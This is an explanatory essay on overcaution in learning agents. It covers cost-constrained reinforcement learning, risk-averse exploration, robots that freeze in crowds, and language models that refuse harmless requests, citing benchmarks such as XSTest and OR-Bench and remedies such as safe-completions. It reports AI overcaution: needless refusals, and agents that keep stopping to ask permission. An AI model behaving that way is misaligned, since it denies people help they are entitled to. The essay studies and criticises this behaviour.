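where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. A robot with a limit of 0.5 collisions a day gains nothing by cutting its collisions from 0.4 to 0.1, whereas under a penalty it would always gain by having fewer.

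The simplest way to enforce the limit is a fixed penalty weight, like Prasad's. A hard action filter, or shield, instead blocks any action likely to break the limit. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these filters rely on strict assumptions, such as prior knowledge of the environment or a known set of safe actions, and can make exploration too cautious.

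A popular alternative is a penalty weight that changes during training, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The agent maximizes J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d], and the multiplier changes according to how far the cost is from the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_C(π) − d])

Here η sets the size of each change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty weight that rises while the agent exceeds its limit and can fall once the agent is safely below it.

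### When the agent overestimates the cost

Suppose acting has a reward of 10 and a true cost of 0.4, the cost limit is 0.5, and standing still has zero reward and zero cost. The agent should act, but bad luck early on has led it to estimate the cost of acting at 0.8. With a fixed penalty weight of 15, it values acting at 10 − 15 × 0.8 = −2 and stands still, though at the true cost the value would be 10 − 15 × 0.4 = 4. A hard filter that used the same estimate would also block the action, however large the reward. Either way, the agent gathers no more data about acting and never corrects its estimate, which is the hot stove effect again.

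An adaptive multiplier is less likely to get stuck here. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1, and the agent updates λ from its own estimate of the cost. While the agent acts, the estimate is 0.3 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.3 per round. Once λ passes 12.5, acting seems worse than doing nothing, so the agent stands still. Standing still is 0.5 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.5 per round and the agent soon acts again. Overall, it acts in about five rounds out of eight. Each time it acts, it can observe the true cost, and once its estimate drops to 0.4, it acts in every round and λ falls back to 0. If the agent updated λ from measured costs instead, λ would stay at 0.

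Lowering every cost estimate would be unsafe. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) lists errors in the estimated cost among the reasons that some agents break their limits. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that overestimates can usefully discourage exploration in dangerous regions, and that they spread little because the agent avoids actions whose costs are overestimated.

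### Why the penalty overshoots

In the example, the agent changes its behaviour as soon as λ crosses 12.5. A neural network may need many rounds of training to change, and this delay makes the swings larger. λ keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. The penalty is then heavier than necessary, so the cost keeps falling and the agent is overcautious for a while. Eventually λ falls far enough for the agent to become reckless again.

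Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this pattern in a simulated robot task, where the cost and the multiplier λ oscillated throughout training. Changing λ very slowly does not solve this, because the agent may then break the limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues instead made λ also depend on how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast it is rising. This method, borrowed from controllers that hold a machine at a set temperature or speed, damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

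*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls instability a widely recognized challenge. It studies agents in which a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network can wrongly penalize safe places because they are near hazards, much as a person with a wide generalization gradient fears harmless things that resemble a dangerous one.

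### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

A limit on average cost allows rare disasters if the agent does well enough the rest of the time. To guard against them, a designer can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of only the worst episodes. At a level of 5%, these are the worst 5% of episodes.

McCarthy and colleagues used a small grid world called GuardedMaze to show the difference. A short route to the goal passes a spot where a guard is sometimes present. Passing that spot incurs a cost of 20 if the guard is there and 2 if not. A longer route always incurs a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5. The table gives the expected costs for the two versions they tested.

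| Route | Average cost, guard present 15% of the time | Average cost, guard present 10% of the time | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short route meets a limit on the average but badly breaks one on the worst 5%, so a risk-averse agent should take the long route. Standing still also meets the limit on the worst 5%, but it scores lower. The agent loses 1 point for each of its first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal, so it ends with at least −16 if it reaches the goal and −32 if it never does.

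An existing risk-averse agent, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), learned the long route in 6 of 10 training runs when the guard was present 15% of the time, but in only 3 of 10 when the guard was rarer. It could get stuck taking neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long route and so exploring it too little. The success rates fit this explanation but don't prove it.

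WCSAC's adaptive multiplier should have fallen while the agent stood still, reducing the safety penalty. But a smaller penalty may not get the agent moving if it has rarely or never reached the goal by the long route, because it has little or no experience of that route leading to reward.

### Exploring optimistically

McCarthy and colleagues' own agent, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), takes a more hopeful view of actions it is unsure about, but only while exploring. It trains several cost estimators on the same experience and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. For exploration, it replaces the average estimate with a lower one:

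optimistic cost = average estimate − β × standard deviation of the estimates

It raises its reward estimates in a similar way, and gives cost less weight when its optimistic cost estimate is under the limit. The policy it will eventually use remains risk-averse.

Suppose two estimators put the cost of acting at 0.5 and 1.1, which average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With β = 2, the optimistic cost is 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. At a penalty weight of 15, acting now seems to be worth 7 instead of −2, so the agent tries it. As data comes in, both estimates should approach 0.4 and the optimistic adjustment should shrink. If both estimators had started at 0.8, however, the standard deviation would have been zero and the agent would still not act.

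In GuardedMaze, ORAC learned the long route in all 10 runs with the more frequent guard and in 8 of 10 with the rarer one. Ten runs per version is a small sample, but ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 overall, compared with 9 of 20 for WCSAC. McCarthy and colleagues had put a bonus point in one corner to encourage all the agents to explore the long route.

They also report that ORAC learned faster than WCSAC in the version with the more frequent guard, taking 230,000 steps on average compared with 308,000. But they counted each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failures, WCSAC's average works out to about 180,000, so ORAC was more reliable in that version but not faster.

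The gains were smaller in three more complex tasks. In two, a simulated robot had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. In the third, an agent managed a building's energy and had to keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts.

| Task | Worst share of episodes counted | Cost limit | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Worst-case cost, WCSAC | Worst-case cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
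| Goals | 50% | 10 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Goals | 25% | 10 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Buttons | 50% | 10 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Buttons | 25% | 10 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Building | 5% | 720 | −1,417.6 | −1,299.3 | 699.7 | 702.8 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Optimism seems to help most when an agent would otherwise miss a whole strategy, as in the maze.

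ORAC can also break the limit while it is learning. Li and Kooij's method combines optimism with a bound on the cost of collecting data, and other methods gradually enlarge a region that they can certify as safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) found that an intermediate amount of optimism worked best in a simulated balancing task. The agent failed to expand the region it treated as safe when it had less optimism, and it spent too much time exploring when it had more.

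### Learning only from failure

A designer can also apply CVaR to the return itself, so that the agent maximizes its average return over its worst episodes. A common method runs a batch of episodes, discards all but the worst 5%, and adjusts the policy to improve those. This can prevent the agent from learning anything.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, discovered this in the original version of the maze, with batches of 400 episodes. The agent sometimes took the safe long route in up to half the episodes, but it never learned from these successes because they were never among the worst 20. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in any of the worst 20 episodes, and each scored exactly −32. Because the scores were identical, they gave the method no basis for encouraging some actions over others, and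 learning stopped. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

More practice is unlikely to help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of episodes share the same lowest score, the chance of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million. In their remedy, training starts with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones. It also uses more episodes where the guard is present and expensive. The agent learned the long route with both changes, but learned the short one with gradual narrowing alone.

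In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that, with the right cap, this method has the same best policy as maximizing CVaR. In a version of the maze, all six runs with capping found the long route, while none of the six runs with the standard method reached the goal.

They also tested a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. The agent's goal was to do as well as possible in the worst fifth of games. The standard method learned to bet nothing. Calculations show that betting an eighth of its tokens each time would gain an average of about 1.2 tokens in the worst fifth of games, so betting nothing was overcautious even by the agent's own risk-averse standard.

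CVaR doesn't necessarily have this effect when an agent can plan ahead with a model. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) compared planning methods in another version of the maze. The methods that maximize average return had about 60 catastrophic outcomes each, while the two that account for risk had 1.3 and 0 and scored better on their worst outcomes.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also freeze because its model of other people is wrong. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a robot crossing a dense crowd. Beyond a certain level of complexity, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

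Uncertainty can make the robot freeze, but it is not the only cause. The further ahead the robot predicts, the less sure it is where each person will be, until the possible positions fill the room. Several researchers therefore tried to improve the predictions. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. If people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. In reality, people make room for one another and would often let the robot through.

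The robot overestimates the danger because it assumes that people won't change their paths in response to it. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, warn that assuming everyone will get out of the way would instead make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous.

Trautman and Krause's solution is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict all the paths together. The model starts with how likely each path is on its own. For every pair of walkers and every moment, it then multiplies the probability by

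1 − α exp(−distance / 2h²)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly walkers avoid each other and h sets how much space they keep. The factor is close to 1 when two walkers are far apart and drops to 1 − α when they are in the same place. The most likely set of paths is therefore one in which everyone, including the robot, gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that set, observes what people do, and calculates again.

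Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in 488 runs with several planners and human operators. A planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. A cooperative planner that also allowed for people's different destinations was unsafe in 19% of 108. Part of this gap arose because the first planner faced denser crowds. If the cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowd densities, and its failure rate at each density had stayed the same, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs, half the first planner's rate. In the densest crowds, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the planners consistently failed.

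Trying to avoid everyone can itself be dangerous. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to stay out of people's way. *Frozone* (2020) offers a solution that doesn't depend on people cooperating. In moderately dense crowds, its robot predicts where it might get trapped and steers around that area.

### Telling restraint from collapse

A few measurements can help a designer tell whether an agent that does little is sensibly respecting its limit or has undergone reward collapse.

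State coverage is the share of possible situations the agent still visits. It usually falls as an agent learns, because a skilled agent explores less. A fall is therefore worrying only if the return also falls or stays low. An agent that keeps to one good route and one that never leaves its starting corner may both have low coverage, but only the first reaches the goal.

A large unused cost budget is another warning sign of overcaution. The frozen agent in GuardedMaze has a cost of 0 when its limit is 5. But the designer must measure the cost in the same way as the limit. In the goal task, WCSAC's limit of 10 applied to the average cost of the worst half of episodes. That average was 8.7, so WCSAC used most of its budget, although its average cost over all episodes was only 5.0. An agent can also be overcautious while using almost all its budget. In the building task, WCSAC used 97% of its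 budget but earned less reward than ORAC did within the same limit.

The most direct evidence of overcaution is that the agent earns a lower return than a policy already known to be safe. In the maze, a simple program that always took the long route would outscore a frozen agent by at least 16 points without breaking the limit. If no such program exists, the designer can compare the agent with one that does nothing. Mead and colleagues suggest that a risk-averse policy should beat this baseline in any task where risk aversion is useful, so a score near the baseline suggests that the agent has stopped attempting the task.

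Standing still is sometimes the best option. If acting had a true cost of 0.8 and the limit of 0.5 applied to every attempt, the agent would be right not to move, even with low coverage and an unused budget. A designer who suspects that the estimated cost is too high can have the agent try the avoided action a few times in simulation or under supervision. An average cost near 0.8 would justify standing still, while one near 0.4 would show that the agent should be acting.

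## Do language models trained to refuse overgeneralize in the same way?

A chatbot that refuses a harmless question fails to do its job, as does a robot that avoids harm by standing still. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 complaint that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 model refused to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. The model seemed to react to the word "kill" much as a person bitten by one dog reacts to another.

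### How a model learns to refuse

Developers of a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first train it to continue text. At that stage it may help with harmful requests as readily as with harmless ones. They then train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with harmless requests paired with answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimizes roughly as

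L = α × L_harmful + (1 − α) × L_harmless

L_harmful is high when the model is unlikely to refuse the harmful requests, and L_harmless is high when it is unlikely to answer the harmless ones. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count.

This formula doesn't specify which part of a request made it harmful. In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, someone wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but the phrases "create a video" and "can you help me" are paired with the same refusal, so the model may learn to refuse other requests that contain them. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues "refusal triggers".

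To test this, they had another model remove the harmful part of each training request, then rewrite the rest in versions that resembled the original less and less. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a cabinet legally, and finally one about safely obtaining documents from an office. They gave these requests to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with its original safety training removed. The table shows how often it refused.

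| Harmless request | Before refusal training | After training on refusals and answers (α = 0.2) | After training on refusals only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same details, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details may be dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The middle column shows a shallow generalization gradient. In a model's internal representations, the harmless questions it refused were also closer to the triggers than the questions it answered.

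### Testing with safe and unsafe questions

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test, *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, they paired a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. The unsafe questions are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

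They tested some models with and without a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) that emphasized safety. The last column below gives d′, the measure used earlier for the impala's hearing, calculated from their figures. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe questions better.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Unsafe questions fully refused | d′ |
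|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with safety prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama 2, without | 14% | 97.5% | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B, with safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, without | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.5 |

Removing the prompt from Llama 2 mostly changed its threshold for refusing. GPT-4 refused as many unsafe questions as Llama 2 did without the prompt, but fewer than half as many safe ones, so it was better at telling safe questions from unsafe ones. The d′ values are rough because, when a model refuses nearly every unsafe question, a few different answers would change them noticeably.

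Röttger and colleagues attribute overcautious refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. They could not check this against the training data because the companies had not published it. The explanation also doesn't fit all the refusals. Llama 2 with its safety prompt fully refused 24 of 25 questions about things like killing a character in a video game, and in most cases it recognized that the setting was safe. This is more like fearing a dog one knows to be harmless than mistaking a harmless dog for a dangerous one.

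XSTest soon became too easy for newer models, so Cui and colleagues generated 80,000 prompts by having one model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones and three others vote on whether the results were safe. They selected about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful ones. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones (rank correlation 0.89).

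Some models were exceptions to the pattern, but in others, refusals of safe and harmful prompts rose or fell together between versions. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 57% of the hard safe prompts. The January 2024 version refused only 13%, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful ones. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 10% of the hard safe prompts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88% and also refused far more of the harmful ones.

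These rates overstate how often ordinary users met a refusal, since the hard prompts were chosen because models had refused them. Some of the refusals may also have been right. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could be harmful. That is up to 1,440 of 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard set, and choosing prompts that models refused would tend to select the harmful ones.

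### Both kinds of error in newer models

Needless refusals have since become rare in developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, compares several models on clearly harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model without a system prompt and with the one used on its website.

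| Model | Harmful requests handled badly, no prompt | Same, with prompt | Harmless requests refused, no prompt | Same, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The prompt reduced harmful answers and increased needless refusals in all four models. For Fable 5.1, it prevented about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and caused about 3 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. But this tradeoff didn't hold between all the models, since Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures, with and without the prompt. The grading was strict enough to mark down some answers that discouraged drug use but explained how to make an injection safer.

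Even if a model refuses only 0.34% of harmless requests, most of its refusals could be needless if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one sensitive request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million, the model would refuse about 3,400 harmless requests and deal safely with about 995 harmful ones. This may still be a good threshold by the impala's rule, depending on how much harm the 995 would have done.

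Progress has not been steady. In 2025, Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Its successor Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports, but its rate of needless refusals rose from 0.13% to 0.23%. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

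OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 do, and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats.

Anthropic's figures leave out a large source of needless refusals. Separate programs called classifiers monitor conversations with its strongest models and can block an answer that the model would have given. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from two independent testers. Artificial Analysis met fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

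Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, then retrained it on new data made from those rules. Biology blocks fell by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), though work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked because people could also misuse it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. This follows the cost rule, since a more capable model could do more harm with each request it wrongly accepted.

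Agents that carry out tasks face the same trade-off. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, working as a coding agent, refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Counting refusals would not detect overcaution in an agent that accepts a task and then keeps stopping to ask for permission.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to train on harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues turned their refusal triggers into 248 such examples and compared them with about 22,000 general ones. The results for the Llama 3 model were:

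| | Before refusal training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused school maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused general questions | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused hard OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Did not refuse harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A small number of well-chosen contrasts reduced needless refusals far more than a large number of unrelated ones, but the model let more harmful requests through. Xue and colleagues' figures for this model contradict their claim that the method brought needless refusals below the level before training. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is also much worse than anything a major developer would release, so the experiment is better evidence about the cause of needless refusals than about how much the method would improve released models. A related proposal,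 *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), trains models on the reasons for refusing but leaves out the statement of refusal.

OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to reason about a written safety policy before they answer a request, which should help a model distinguish a Python process from a person. But more reasoning doesn't always reduce needless refusals. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that extended thinking increased them in Opus 4.5.

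In 2025 OpenAI changed what it rewarded. A model trained to choose between full compliance and refusal has to guess what the user intends, and many questions in biology or cybersecurity could come from a student or an attacker. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead trained models to give as much help as the safety policy allows. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and another for safety, s, and the reward is

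r = h × s

Suppose, with invented scores, that a detailed answer to a risky chemistry question has h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.09. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, while general safety information with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. Refusing is still safe, but it is no longer an easy way to get a high reward. A refusal that includes an explanation and suggests alternatives can also score highly for helpfulness.

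Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in this part of their training. The new method made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. Human reviewers judged a separate set of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

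This gain probably came more from better refusals than from fewer needless ones. On the 9,000 prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless ones. A curt refusal scores 1 and safety advice that doesn't help with the task scores 2, so politer refusals alone would raise the score. Someone with a legitimate question might still not get an answer. *Refuse without Refusal* tells its human raters to count a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information, and some safe completions would count as refusals under that rule.

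### How far the comparison with phobias goes

Language models and people both avoid things that resemble a danger, and both do so less as the resemblance weakens. Both can also give danger too much weight, and a strict system prompt has roughly this effect on a model. But people and monkeys seem to have a bias against learning from irrelevant cues. Cook and Mineka's monkeys, for example, learned to fear snakes but not flowers. Language models apparently lack this bias, so their developers have to supply contrasting examples that show which cues matter.

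The largest difference is that a person's avoidance keeps the fear behind it from fading, while a deployed model's refusals don't sustain its aversion. Conversations with users don't normally change the model's weights, so whether it has refused or answered 10,000 harmless questions about Python processes, it is just as likely to refuse the next one. The aversion stays the same until a developer changes the model or its instructions.

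The trap could still arise during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers the model has produced itself, so if the model refused a certain kind of harmless question every time, there would be no answer to strengthen. Prasad's agents had the same problem with the feared route. Training on written examples avoids this problem because the examples contain the answer the model should have given, so it works rather like response prevention.

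Developers can lose evidence in a similar way. When a classifier blocks a biology question, nobody sees whether the answer would have been harmless, and biologists who keep getting blocked may stop asking. But a developer can test blocked questions privately, and users can complain. Meta's researchers dropped Llama 2's default safety prompt after an early draft of XSTest and criticism from others drew attention to its needless refusals.

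## Can caution be made to shrink as the agent learns?

A deployed language model stays as cautious as its developer left it, but an agent that keeps learning could start out cautious and relax as it discovers where the danger is. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues propose that the brain does something like this, giving fear more control when outcomes are surprising and less when they become predictable. Engineers have developed other methods, which start with behaviour known to be safe and permit more as evidence comes in.

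### A fear weight that follows surprise

Mahajan and colleagues built an agent that learns from each outcome R in two ways. Its instrumental system uses ordinary Q-learning, with rewards and punishments added together, so the surprise at each step is

δ = R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A separate fear system ignores rewards and learns only how much pain to expect in each state:

p = −min(R, 0)

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α[p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s)]

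A painful outcome of R = −0.1 becomes p = 0.1, while any reward becomes p = 0. So if the agent finds food in a place where it was once hurt, its fear of the place falls no faster than after an uneventful visit.

The fear weight ω, between 0 and 1, then mixes the two systems:

score of withdrawing = (1 − ω)Q(s, withdraw) + ωV_p(s)

score of any other action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

The agent chooses at random but favours higher scores, more strongly as training goes on.

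Suppose approaching has an instrumental value of 0.8, withdrawing has an instrumental value of 0.2, and the learned punishment value is 0.5. At ω = 0.3, approaching scores 0.56 and withdrawing 0.29. At ω = 0.7, approaching scores 0.24 and withdrawing 0.41. The scores are equal at ω = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Above that, the agent usually withdraws, although approaching still has four times the instrumental value of withdrawing.

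More generally, the agent approaches only if the value of approaching exceeds that of withdrawing by more than V_p × ω/(1 − ω). The multiplier ω/(1 − ω) is 0.43 at ω = 0.3, 1 at ω = 0.5 and 9 at ω = 0.9, so fear becomes much harder to outweigh as ω approaches 1.

In the flexible version of the agent, ω depends on a running average of recent surprises, Ω:

Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α)Ω + α_Ω α|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

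The number α_Ω sets how quickly the average changes, and κ converts it into a fear weight. In the main simulation, α was 0.1, α_Ω was 0.6 and κ was 6.5, so each update moved Ω 6% of the way towards the size of the latest surprise. If ω had just reached 1 and every prediction then came true, ω would fall below 0.55 within ten updates, and the agent in the example would start to approach again.

Pleasant surprises also raise ω, because the formula uses only the size of δ. If ω starts at zero, reaching a goal worth 1 would raise it to 0.39, and stepping on a square that hurts by 0.1 would raise it to about 0.04. This is odd for a fear system, although ω has little effect in places where the agent expects no pain.

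Both V_p and ω start at zero in the simulations, so the only inborn part of the agent's fear is the set of movements that count as withdrawal. Mahajan and colleagues found these movements by first training an agent in the same maze with punishments and no rewards. In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that an agent would have to meet a vast amount of danger during this stage, and Mahajan and colleagues replied that the stage represents evolution. But evolution could not prepare an animal for one particular maze, so the simulated agent has better instincts than a real animal would.

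### Fixed and flexible fear in simulated mazes

In the main simulation, the agent crossed a grid from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, some squares on the way caused 0.1 of pain, and one move in ten went astray. Mahajan and colleagues ran each version of the agent for 1,000 episodes and measured its total pain and steps while it learned. Of the fixed weights they tried (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), 0.5 led to the least pain, but the agent took more steps than with less fear. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures. An episode ended only when the agent found the goal, so an agent too fearful to head for it kept wandering and getting hurt.

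The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent with a weight of 0.5, and took far fewer steps. Its fear weight fell as it learned but settled at 0.42, because the stray moves kept producing unexpected outcomes. Mahajan and colleagues did not compare it with an agent whose weight was fixed at 0.42, so part of the improvement may have come from a better level of fear rather than from the ability to adjust that level.

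Flexibility had a clearer benefit when the environment changed. In a simulation in the appendix to *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, the goal moved to another corner after 500 episodes. The flexible agent found it efficiently, while the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 stuck to its old habits. Another maze modelled chronic pain, in which fear of moving can keep a person from discovering that movement would bring relief. The agent started in a painful area and could stay still or move to a goal. An agent with constant fear often stayed still and kept getting hurt, whereas the flexible agent overcame its fear and reached the goal.

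Two more mazes show how constant fear distorts what an agent learns. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward involved at least 0.5 of pain. After discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and an agent without fear chose each arm about equally often. With more fear, the agent went right less often and, through the hot stove effect, learned less about the squares that led there. Given that small difference in value, though, the fearful agent lost little by going left.

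The second maze had three routes with different amounts of pain. Pain fell as the fixed weight rose to 0.7, but at higher weights both pain and the number of steps could rise. At 0.9 the agent spent much of its time on the longest route, which was painless, but stray moves during this long search sometimes took it onto painful squares.

The best fixed weight therefore differed between mazes, which is the main argument for letting ω vary. But the flexible agent also has two settings, α_Ω and κ, and Mahajan and colleagues searched for good values in each maze separately. They claim only that suitable values exist, and they show that nearby values also work. Which values are suitable depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward and punishment in the main simulation were ten times as large, surprises would be too, and with the same κ the fear weight would stay at its maximum of 1, so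 the agent would ignore reward altogether.

### The jellyfish experiment

Mahajan and colleagues looked for flexible fear in people by showing 28 healthy volunteers jellyfish of four colours in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a volunteer had to touch the jellyfish or pull their hand back, and might then receive a painful shock. Touching was correct for one colour and pulling back for another. The correct action led to a shock 20% of the time and the wrong one 80%. For the other two colours, the chance of a shock during the first half of the experiment was 50% whatever the volunteer did. In the second half, touching became correct for one of these colours and pulling back for the other.

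If fear follows uncertainty, people should have pulled back too often in the first half, and less so once all four colours were predictable. They should also have been slow to touch and quick to pull back. Volunteers did learn the task. They received 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 expected from guessing and 66 from making the correct choice every time. But none of the four direct tests of the prediction reached the usual standard of statistical significance, p < 0.05:

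| Prediction | p |
|---|---|
| Too much pulling back in the first half | 0.0504 |
| Less of it in the second half | 0.76 |
| Faster pulling back than touching in the first half | 0.088 |
| A smaller difference in speed in the second half | 0.149 |

Volunteers touched the jellyfish more often than they pulled back. Mahajan and colleagues argue that counts alone cannot distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one, so they fitted four models to the choices. They scored each model by how well it predicted choices left out of the fitting, and lower scores are better. The last column converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave to the choice a volunteer made.

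| Model | Score | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning only | 8,201.5 | 54.3% |
| With a constant preference for touching or pulling back | 7,960.0 | 55.3% |
| With fixed fear as well | 7,947.8 | 55.4% |
| With flexible fear instead | 7,863.8 | 55.7% |

Flexible fear improved the score much more than fixed fear did, although the absolute improvement was very small. The ranking was the same when the models also had to predict reaction times. Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a fear that faded with practice, or as people got used to the shocks, might explain the improvement just as well. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some colours less predictable in the second half. They had no separate measure of fear because movement spoiled their skin conductance recordings.

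### Is a separate fear system necessary?

One reviewer doubted that the agent needed a separate fear system, since an ordinary Q-learner that gave every punishment several times its usual weight might avoid pain just as well. Mahajan and colleagues concede that they did not make this comparison, and the final paper does not claim that the fear system is necessary. They suggest that the fear system may be how the brain gives punishment extra weight, because researchers know much more about the brain regions involved in fear than about any regions that scale punishment.

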